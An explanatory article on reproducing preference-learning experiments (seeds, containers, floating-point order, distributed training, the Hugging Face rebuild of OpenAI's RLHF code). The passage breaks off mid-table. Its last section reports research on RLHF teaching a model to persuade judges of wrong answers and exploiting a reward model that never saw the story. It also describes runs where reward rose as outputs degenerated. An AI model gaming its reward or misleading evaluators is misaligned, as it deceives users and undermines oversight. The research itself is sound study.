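# Containers and distributed training for reproducible alignment experiments

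## What a preference-learning run consists of and what it means to repeat one

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Companies use it to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, also use it in experiments. They train a model on preferences and then measure how its behaviour has changed, for instance whether it has become easier to trick or more convincing when it is wrong. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns to predict human preferences and another learns to produce responses that the first predicts people will prefer.

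Such an experiment may give a different result when it is repeated. The second team may have missed a detail of the code, installed a newer library, spread the work over a different number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), or drawn different random numbers. Containers package a program with the software it needs, so that it finds the same files on another machine. Distributed-training systems split a run over many GPUs, which makes large runs possible but adds some differences of its own. How much either one helps depends on where the two runs differ and on what counts as the same result.

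### The stages of a run

A run begins with a base model, a neural network that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt one of OpenAI's early RLHF experiments, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their pipeline is a convenient example because it has all the classic stages and they recorded the settings for each.

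Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model continues to train on next-token prediction, now using example responses, in this case 116,722 summaries written by people. For each batch of 128 examples, the training program computes a gradient (the direction to move each of the model's weights to make the right tokens more likely) and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. The main random choice here is the order of the examples. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, would be another, but Huang and colleagues disabled it throughout. The later reinforcement-learning stage compares the probabilities of the same tokens before and after an update, and dropout would change those probabilities from one pass to the next even without an update.

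Next comes the reward model, which scores responses. Labellers look at two summaries of the same post and pick one. The team then copies the SFT model and attaches a new output layer, with random starting weights, that produces a single number. Training on 92,858 labelled pairs minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

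Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected. $D$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model with weights $\phi$ gives a response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so it does not fix the general level of the scores. The random choices are the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the pairs.

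Reinforcement learning then starts with another copy of the SFT model as the policy, the language model being trained. The policy writes a response to each prompt (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in steps of limited size to make high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy near its starting point, the program subtracts a penalty from each score. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

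Most of the randomness enters at this stage. For every token, the policy assigns a probability to each entry in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random, here at a temperature of 0.7, which favors the likelier tokens. One million rollouts of 53 tokens each make 53 million draws. The program also reshuffles the prompts after each full pass through them, about eight times in all. The feedback loop matters more than the number of draws, and I think it is the decisive factor. Each batch of rollouts comes from a policy that earlier rollouts have shaped, so one different token near the start can change all the training data that follows.

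A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group. Much of the engineering evidence about reinforcement learning on language models comes from GRPO runs on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer and the run uses no learned model of human preferences.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy straight on the preference pairs:

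$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbols $x$, $y_c$, $y_r$, $D$, $\mathbb{E}$ and $\sigma$ are defined as above. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the SFT model, whose weights stay frozen. $s_\theta(x,y)$ serves as a reward score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a shift in probability affects it. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With dropout off, the only random choice is the order of the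 pairs. DPO is the easier method to repeat because every run trains on the same text.

Evaluation reintroduces randomness. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judge whether a new summary was better than the human one, and they randomised which summary came first because such judges can favour one position over the other. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to every test prompt and had another model decide which were refusals. The sampled responses, the order of presentation and the choice of judge can all change the final score even when the trained model stays the same.

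### What a seed controls

A computer draws its "random" numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting state into a long sequence. The seed is the number that sets the starting state. The same generator run from the same seed produces the same sequence. Huang and colleagues used the seeds 44413, 55513, 66613 and 77713.

A seed reproduces the same random numbers only if the generator is also the same. One integer cannot represent the full internal state of a modern generator, and two libraries may turn the same integer into different states, so *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) recommends saving the complete state. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Its remedy is a generator that computes the number at position *i* directly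 from the seed and *i*, so the numbers do not depend on which chip does the work or how the work is divided.

A seed also doesn't control everything that can vary between runs. In the SFT and DPO runs of Chang and colleagues, it set only the order of the training examples and did not control the arithmetic.

### Three aims that go by the same name

Someone repeating a run may want one of three things. Bitwise reproducibility means that two runs produce identical weights, bit for bit. Statistical reproducibility means that runs with new seeds support the same conclusion within a stated spread. Independent reimplementation means that another team reaches the same conclusion with its own code, written from the description.

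These kinds of repetition serve different purposes. An exact match lets an auditor confirm that the published recipe produced the published model. It also helps with debugging, because any change in the output must come from the change somebody made. But an exact repetition can't show whether a finding is due to luck or a bug, because it reproduces both. Repeating the run with new seeds tests for luck but leaves any bug in place. Independent code can expose the bug, though if the results disagree, either program could be at fault.

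A result can pass one test of reproducibility and fail another. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds. Its average score on the validation pairs was 0.93 with a standard deviation of 2.39, so the raw scores hardly agreed. Its accuracy at predicting the labellers' choices was 66.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These runs would satisfy someone who wants to know how well such a model predicts human choices, but not someone who expects identical numbers.

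Sources disagree on what "reproduced" and "replicated" mean. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, calls results "reproduced" when an independent group obtains them using the authors' own materials, and "replicated" when the group develops its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that it had just swapped the two terms, so badges from before mid-May 2020 use them the other way round. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls reimplementation "independent reproducibility", while *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classes it as replicability and requires only qualitatively similar results. It is therefore safer to state the aim of a repeat run than to rely on either term.

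For exact repetition, Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation returns the same bits each time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility across different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of most training software offers only determinism.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most language-model training uses a 16-bit number format called bf16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 that is enough for even numbers only. Take 256 + 1. The exact answer, 257, needs nine digits, so the computer must round it, and since 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, the standard rule picks the neighbour whose last digit is zero, which is 256. Add another 1 and the same thing happens:

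- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the second line the two small numbers are added first and make 2, which is large enough not to be rounded away. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with less round numbers. In bf16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 comes to about 1.008 if the small numbers are added first, and to exactly 1 if the 1.0 is added earlier. In the 32-bit format both orders give the same result, though order can still change the last digit of other sums. GPUs often use 32 bits for the running total inside a matrix multiplication, which reduces the effect, but they don't do so everywhere. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, for example, the training software accumulated gradients in bf16.

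GPUs change the order of addition because they split a long list over thousands of parallel lanes and then combine the partial sums. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the order to both hardware and software. The wiring of the matrix multiplication circuits fixes the order at the lowest level, and it differs between generations of chip; on NVIDIA's A100, one step adds eight products to the running total. Above that level, software picks a kernel (a small GPU program) based on the matrix shapes, number format and library version, and different kernels split the sum in different places. A new library version can therefore change the order, and so can a larger batch, which means that a response may depend on how many other requests the GPU processes with it.

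Under fixed conditions, such a pattern is the same every time. Real unpredictability comes from atomic additions, where many threads add to one memory location as each finishes, in an order that depends on the state of the chip at that moment. When Cankaya only generated text, with hardware, software and batch fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with certain kernels for compressed models that used atomic additions. Exact repetition is less assured in training. Chang and colleagues note that their seed controlled neither the backward pass of attention (the part of the gradient computation that handles links between tokens) nor the summing across GPUs, and they had not switched on any deterministic setting. PyTorch, the most common training framework, has deterministic alternatives. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*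 (2024) examines how much they slow computation and how well they are documented.

A difference in the last digit can change the generated text when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model that always takes the likeliest token gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration. On another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with a different sentence. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The set has only 30 problems, so three more or fewer correct answers shift accuracy by 10 points. During reinforcement learning, a changed sentence also changes the training data, because the model trains on its own output.

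### Containers and what stays outside them

A container image is a stored snapshot of the files a program runs with: system files, Python, PyTorch, NVIDIA's mathematics libraries and usually the experiment's own code. Starting the image creates a container, a running program that sees those files instead of the ones installed on the machine. People build images from a Dockerfile, a text file of installation commands, and label them with tags. A tag can later be moved to a different image, but an image's digest, a cryptographic hash of its contents, always identifies the same image. Rebuilding from an old Dockerfile may not reproduce the original image, because the commands may fetch newer packages or fail.

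The container gets everything else from the host machine and its cluster. It shares the core of the host's operating system, and with it the GPU driver, while the cluster provides the GPUs and the network between them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a trained model, with the software toolchain in one entry and the GPU design, driver and network layout in another. An image can preserve most of the toolchain but none of the hardware. This matters for arithmetic in particular, because the image fixes which GPU kernels are available, but the GPU affects which of them run and how its circuits add numbers.

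### Splitting a run over many GPUs

In data parallelism, each GPU processes a different part of the batch, and the GPUs then sum their gradients so that they all take the same step. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix operations across GPUs, which add up their partial results. Plain data parallelism keeps a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer states (running averages and other numbers that the optimizer keeps for each weight) on every GPU. Sharding saves memory by dividing these among the GPUs. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, the ZeRO-1 setting divides the optimizer states, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well.

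All of these rearrange additions. Suppose three GPUs contribute 256, 1 and 1 to the same gradient entry. In bf16, the total is 256 if the sum starts from 256, but 258 if the two 1s are added first. Chang and colleagues read DeepSpeed's code and found that ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-3 use the same number formats throughout and differ only in the order and grouping of the sums. The number of GPUs can also change the data. Donaghy and colleagues observe that with ordinary data loaders, changing the number of data-parallel workers changes the composition of the batches, even with the same seed. They avoid this by fixing one global sequence of training text and distributing it across however many GPUs there are.

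### Why reinforcement learning uses two engines

Generating responses and computing gradients from them use a GPU differently. Generation produces one token of a response per pass and reads the model's weights from memory on every pass, so processing many responses at once increases throughput. Gradient computation processes each finished response as a whole, using large matrix multiplications, and stores intermediate results for the backward pass. Large reinforcement-learning runs therefore use a sampling engine such as vLLM or SGLang to generate the rollouts and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron to compute the gradients. After an update, the new weights are copied to the sampling engine.

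Using separate engines for sampling and training increases throughput but creates a mismatch. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two engines load the same weights but give the same token different probabilities, because they use different kernels, orders of addition and precisions. The algorithm therefore learns from text sampled from a slightly different model than the one it updates. The paper's experiments use automatically scored mathematics problems, but an RLHF run on the same two engines would have the same mismatch because the engines cause it. DPO needs a sampling engine only for evaluation after training.

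### Where two runs can differ

- Code: the losses, the preparation of the data, and small decisions that a paper may leave out.
- Settings: learning rate, batch size, $\beta$, number of steps.
- Software environment: the versions of the framework, the GPU libraries and the driver.
- Distributed arithmetic: the model and number of GPUs, the form of parallelism and the sharding setting.
- Sampling: the temperature, the sampling engine and the size of its batches.
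- Seeds: the starting weights of the reward model's new layer, the order of the data, the token draws.
- Evaluation: the test prompts, the number of responses to each, the judge and its instructions.

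## Rebuilding OpenAI's RLHF experiments from code and papers

In 2019 OpenAI used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or physically descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. A larger project on Reddit summaries followed in 2020. OpenAI released code for both, but outsiders had trouble reproducing the models' behaviour with their own implementations. Researchers at Hugging Face then rebuilt the two projects in turn. Huang and colleagues published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, on the 2019 code, in October 2023. Their longer paper of March 2024, which supplied the example pipeline in the previous section, covers the 2020 project.

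### Getting the 2019 code to run again

The 2023 team required its new program, written in PyTorch and JAX, to reproduce the learning curves of OpenAI's program, so the team first had to get OpenAI's program running.

The README of *lm-human-preferences*, OpenAI's 2019 code, lists Python 3.7.3, TensorFlow 1.13.1, and NVIDIA's CUDA 10.0 and cuDNN 7.6.2 libraries as requirements. OpenAI tested training on machines with eight V100 GPUs.

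Finding a suitable machine was harder. The code could not run on a single V100 because it has no gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in pieces and adds up the gradients before each update. Instead, it splits the batch over eight GPUs. Eight V100s with 16 GB each ran out of memory, and eight of NVIDIA's newer A100s could not run TensorFlow 1.x. Huang and colleagues attributed this to an incompatibility with "Cuda 8+". That can't be literally right, since the code requires CUDA 10.0. They probably meant compute capability 8.0, NVIDIA's version number for the A100's design, which is newer than CUDA 10.0. That left eight V100s with 32 GB each, which the team found only on Amazon's cloud service, for $31.21 an hour.

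Some of the data was also missing. An earlier copy of OpenAI's README shows that OpenAI originally kept its files in Google's cloud. It later moved them to Microsoft's and warned that the code might no longer work. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, the user shuyuthriving asked the Hugging Face team to upload the book passages and a Reddit training file because neither was available any more. The team replaced the lost data with similar public datasets. Its substitute for the book passages, a public copy of BookCorpus, was already split into sentences, so the team turned off the step in OpenAI's code that trims each passage to start and end at a full stop.

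The baseline was therefore a new set of runs of OpenAI's program on replacement data. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, an online log of the comparison, lists 40 and 41 runs of the old program on the two style tasks, against 9 and 10 of the new one. The team overlaid the curves and called them nearly identical. This is good evidence that the two programs do the same thing, but it doesn't verify the figures OpenAI published in 2019. Those came from a 774-million-parameter model, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The matching curves come from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the only model on which OpenAI had tested the released code.

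### One optimizer, two formulas

The most surprising difference between the programs was in Adam, the optimizer both used to turn gradients into weight updates. TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam compute slightly different updates.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient. At step $t$ it changes the weight $\theta$ as follows:

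$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+e_t}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two averages change (they are unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty). The first fraction corrects for both averages starting at zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones, and $e_t$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The frameworks differ only in $e_t$, which is the constant setting $\varepsilon$ in TensorFlow and $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ in PyTorch. The PyTorch value starts far smaller and grows towards $\varepsilon$.

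Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.00001 at the first step, with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. Then $m_1$ is 0.000001, $\sqrt{v_1}$ is about 0.00000032, and the correction is 0.316.

- TensorFlow: $e_1$ = 0.00001, and the weight moves by 0.03 times the learning rate.
- PyTorch: $e_1$ = 0.00000032, and the weight moves by 0.5 times the learning rate.

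PyTorch's early updates are more aggressive than TensorFlow's for weights with small gradients. With the same settings, the same small gradient can produce a step 16 times larger in PyTorch. The difference hardly matters for a gradient of 0.01, where the step is 0.97 times the learning rate in TensorFlow and 1.00 times in PyTorch. It also fades over training, and by step 1,000 PyTorch's $e_t$ has reached about 80% of TensorFlow's.

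To see what this did to a real run, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and fed them to the new one. Both programs then learned from identical text, which took the randomness of sampling out of the comparison. The team also wrote a version of Adam for PyTorch that follows TensorFlow's formula. After two epochs the measurements were:

| Measurement | OpenAI's TensorFlow program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
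|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of cases in which PPO clipped the probability ratio | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The probability ratio is a token's probability after the update divided by its probability before. PPO limits the size of its steps by clipping this ratio when it is more than 0.2 away from 1. One token's ratio reached 1.81 when the new program used PyTorch's own Adam. After switching to TensorFlow's formula for Adam, the program came close to the original on every line.

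The small GPT-2 reached about the same final performance with either formula. On GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, PyTorch's Adam caused large early spikes. In one seed, the KL divergence from the starting model reached 17.5, even though the set-up adjusts the penalty to hold it near 6.

### Padding and the end of a text

Prompts have different lengths, but a GPU processes them as a rectangular block, so the program pads the short ones with filler tokens. A language model also takes each token's position as input, and OpenAI's code skips the filler when it counts positions. If a prompt is one real token followed by two fillers, and the response has three tokens, the positions are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, and the four real tokens get 0, 1, 2 and 3.

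Huang and colleagues put the filler on the left, as Hugging Face's generation function requires, so they had to pass in position numbers to give the real tokens positions 0 to 3 again. The model's raw outputs for those tokens then agreed with OpenAI's to within about 0.0001. When the model generated text, however, passing in the same numbers ruined the output, because the library's generation function had already adjusted them.

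OpenAI's 2019 code ignores the end-of-text token, which a model produces to signal that it has finished, and always samples the full 24 tokens of a response. Hugging Face's library stops generating when it reaches the token by default. To match OpenAI, the team had to remove the token from the model's generation settings, because leaving it out of the settings passed to the generation function had no effect.

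The summarisation work depends on this token even more. Many programs also use it as the padding token, since GPT-2 has none of its own. Huang and colleagues advise against this in the 2024 paper because the training program masks out padding during SFT. The model would therefore never learn to produce the token and would often keep writing past the end of its summary.

The reward model takes its score only from the position of the end-of-text token. In one example, the scores at the last three positions of a summary were −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, so the reward was 0.65. A program that read the score one position too early would return 0.24 without crashing.

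### Scores and probabilities on the right scale

The loss for reward models doesn't determine the overall level of the scores (see the previous section). This doesn't affect the ranking of two responses, but it matters when the code assigns a fixed score. The 2019 code gives a response −1 if it has no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and the 2024 team gave the same score to summaries with no end-of-text token. This is a penalty if ordinary summaries score 0, but if they score −5, a summary that never ends gains 4 points.

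In 2019 OpenAI rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The program does this both before and after training the reward model. If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the program multiplies each score by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5, which turns a raw score of 5 into 1. In the 2020 work OpenAI only shifted the scores, so that the average score of the human-written summaries is 0. Applying the 2019 method to the 2020 experiment would change the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

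When the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7, the program must also divide the logits by 0.7 when it calculates the probabilities of the sampled tokens. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues left this out and saw the KL divergence rise faster and performance suffer. Dropout would also disturb this calculation, and OpenAI disabled it for policy training in 2019.

Other mismatches were small. TensorFlow computes variance by dividing by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less. For the nine numbers from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, the results are 0.067 and 0.075, but with thousands of values they are practically equal. Adam is the only detail for which the team measured the effect on training against OpenAI's program. For most of the others, the team gives a reason for matching OpenAI but no measured effect on the trained model, so the list can't be read as a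 ranking.

OpenAI's code runs eight processes and seeds each one with the main seed plus 100,003 times the process number. Anyone who runs it on four GPUs loses half of these random streams, even with the same main seed.

### The summarisation results, with Pythia models

The 2023 team also tried the 2019 summarisation task but gave up on it. A run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at the price above, and was brittle. OpenAI's models had learned to copy sentences from the post because labellers preferred copied sentences. In the new runs, the reward rose but the outputs degenerated. The web version of Huang and colleagues' write-up includes a response that repeats "We're dating now" over and over, which the reward model scored at 2.09.

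For the 2024 paper, the group turned instead to OpenAI's 2020 project, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. The group had less information to work from, because the project's README describes the release as code to run the models and gives no commands for training them. The group therefore had to infer some of the procedure. It calls the reuse of prompts during PPO an educated guess, and it only suspects that OpenAI assigned −1 to summaries without an ending. OpenAI's paper and code also disagree on the spread of the starting weights for the reward model's new layer. The spread is $1/(d+1)$ in the paper but $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in the code, where $d$ is the width of the model. For a width of 2,048, the paper's formula gives weights 45 times too small.

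Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for SFT, the reward model and PPO so that others would have less to tune, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately at each stage. They ran each stage at each size with four seeds, on machines with eight H100 GPUs, and released all 36 models with their training logs, including failed runs.

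The paper numbers 25 details. Some are instructions and others are observations about the data or the trained models.

- Data: if a post is too long, cut the last paragraph and not just the last few words, so that one example shrinks from 519 tokens to 449 and not to 512. Human summaries have at most 53 tokens, but the responses in the preference pairs have up to 169.
- Reward model: besides the starting weights and the shift in scores, the team checked padding on the left against padding on the right. The average score of the largest model moved by only 0.0005.
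- PPO: start the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial response, as a copy of the reward model. Rescaling the rewards within each batch is optional, and it made summaries shorter and less popular with the judge. Among summaries of similar length it made little difference.

The formula for Adam is not among them. The team simply lists AdamW, a common variant, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001.

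Larger models did better at each stage, as in OpenAI's work. The reward models agreed with the labellers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the validation pairs, from smallest to largest, and the standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.4 points. OpenAI had collected its labels in batches, and accuracy varied far more between batches than between seeds. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on one batch, no better than chance, and 77.1% on another. The models that the team trained with DPO, on the same pairs in the same order, predicted the labellers' choices less accurately than the reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds.

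In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some of this comes from length, since PPO produced longer summaries, which won more often. But PPO models still beat SFT models when the summaries were of similar length.

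Two of the four smallest models failed. Their KL divergence rose to about 50 and 85, and they wrote summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human summaries less than 20% of the time. Yet the two runs had a higher training reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, so they would have looked like the best of the four from the training curves alone. A team that ran only one seed could have reported either a success or a failure from the same code (a later section covers how many seeds a claim needs).

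The 2024 paper reproduced the trend with model size. It could not be expected to match OpenAI's exact percentages because it used different base models and a different judge. The trend held with new code and a different family of models, which makes it more convincing. But the team used OpenAI's posts, labels and most of its settings, so the agreement doesn't show that the trend would hold on other data.

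### What a pinned environment could have saved

OpenAI had already pinned its main software versions in 2019. A container image would also have stored the installed libraries, so the 2023 team would not have had to set up TensorFlow 1.x. If OpenAI had put the data in the image too, the book passages would not have been lost. But the image would still have failed on an A100 and run out of memory on a 16 GB V100.

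The new code is also hard to reproduce exactly. In *lm-human-preference-details*, the 2023 project's GitHub repository, vwxyzjn's installation notes fix PyTorch at version 2.0.1 but install a Hugging Face library from its main development branch. That command fetches whatever the branch contains on the day it is run, which is a common reason build files stop working over time.

A perfect container image of the 2019 program would have reproduced its curves, but it wouldn't have explained why a PyTorch version behaves differently, because it would have contained only one formula for Adam. Somebody found the difference by writing a second program and running both on the same recorded responses. The image would have made that comparison much easier, which is probably its greatest value for this kind of research. An image would have helped the 2020 project less, because OpenAI's instructions cover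 running the finished models, and the team needed to know how OpenAI had trained them.

### From private scripts to a shared library

The README for the 2024 team's release, *summarize from feedback details*, lists three commands that submit the SFT, reward-model and PPO jobs for all four seeds, and two more scripts that draw the plots.

Several of the details have since moved into TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining. In the current documentation of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the penalty for a missing end-of-text token is an option called `missing_eos_penalty`. The example command trains a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on data from the 2019 descriptiveness task, using the learning rate from the 2024 paper. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives TRL settings for each published method it covers, but a shared library can't supply settings that were never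 published. For example, the entry for the paper that introduced GRPO includes a comment that the paper does not specify its hyperparameters.

Teams that use the same library no longer each have to rediscover how to count padding tokens. But they also share the library's mistakes, so two results from the same trainer are weaker confirmation than two from separate programs. The library also keeps changing. Hugging Face's *TRL* lists DPO and reward modelling as ordinary trainers, but marks KTO, ORPO and several other preference methods as experimental with a test-tube symbol. "Trained with TRL" therefore identifies a program only if the exact version is given, just as "trained with Adam" turned out to need the name of the framework.

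## Re-running the study that found RLHF teaches models to mislead people

The last case compared two separately written programs. Here, a second team ran the first team's own code and got the same training result. The second team noticed only afterward that the code cut off most of each story before passing it to the model.

### The claim and the experiment

If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, RLHF may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether this happens in ordinary training. Earlier studies had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive. Wen and colleagues said they used "a standard RLHF pipeline", and the later dispute is mainly about that phrase.

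The study's main task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The study reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The policy started as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and was trained with SFT on 531 examples, then with PPO.

The team tried two reward models on this task. The general one learned from 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments about the passages. A third experiment used programming problems and had no learned reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The team chose these tests to imitate the simple checks that people write.

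People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes for each question, with the passage on screen. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correctness hardly improved in any of the experiments, but approval rose:

| Experiment | Rise in human approval | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
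|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the general reward model, 76% of the judges made more mistakes on the RLHF model's answers, so a few gullible judges don't explain the increase either. Wen and colleagues published the paper at ICLR in 2025.

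### The same letter for almost every question

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a rerun that began as an attempt to extend the study to feedback from AI models. They started from the released code and ran the reading task with the general reward model. The training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

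But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that came with the code already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. The original researchers had not known this. If the right answers are evenly divided between the letters, a model can score 50% by always giving the same letter, without reading anything.

Chandna and colleagues then found that the code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was 8.5 times smaller. To find out how much the cuts mattered, the team gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one still settled the question unambiguously, which is a strict test. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It is a fairly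 good judge of this, since it chose the right answer from the full story 95% and 92% of the time.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but none of the story, so it couldn't check the answer or tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy usually had too little text to work out the answer, but it could still raise its reward by giving answers that sounded right.

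This is a good explanation of why the policy would learn to persuade, but a weaker one of the repeated letter, which Chandna and colleagues only suspect comes from the cuts. The preference for B was there before PPO began, and outsiders can't check how the original team prepared the stories for SFT because the release doesn't include the SFT code.

Wen and colleagues had tested their training code in another way, by running PPO with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose, which they took as a sign that their RLHF implementation was correct. The test was useful for finding mistakes in PPO, but it could not reveal what the reward model was missing, because the answer key had replaced that model.

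### Training on whole stories

Chandna and colleagues next trained a policy with these changes:

- Stories: the policy and the reward model both received the full text.
- Base model: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for about 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
- Prompts: the policy gave its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original prompt asked for the answer first. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
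- Tuning: the team adjusted the learning rate, its schedule and the KL penalty by hand to suit the new model.

This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The training curve starts lower, at 36%, and reaches 70% after 30,000 rollouts. Guessing would give about 50%, so 36% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Some responses did reach the length limit before giving one, especially in the first 75 steps, so part of the rise from 36% probably came from the policy learning to finish its answers. That makes 49% the fairer starting point.

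Each run occupied eight A100 GPUs for about three days, or 576 GPU-hours. The team could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the machines, so it tested few combinations of the changes. It did make one other important comparison, keeping the new model and prompts but cutting the stories again and hiding them from the reward model.

| Set-up | Story | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
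| Original study, Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Rose | About 52% to about 50% |
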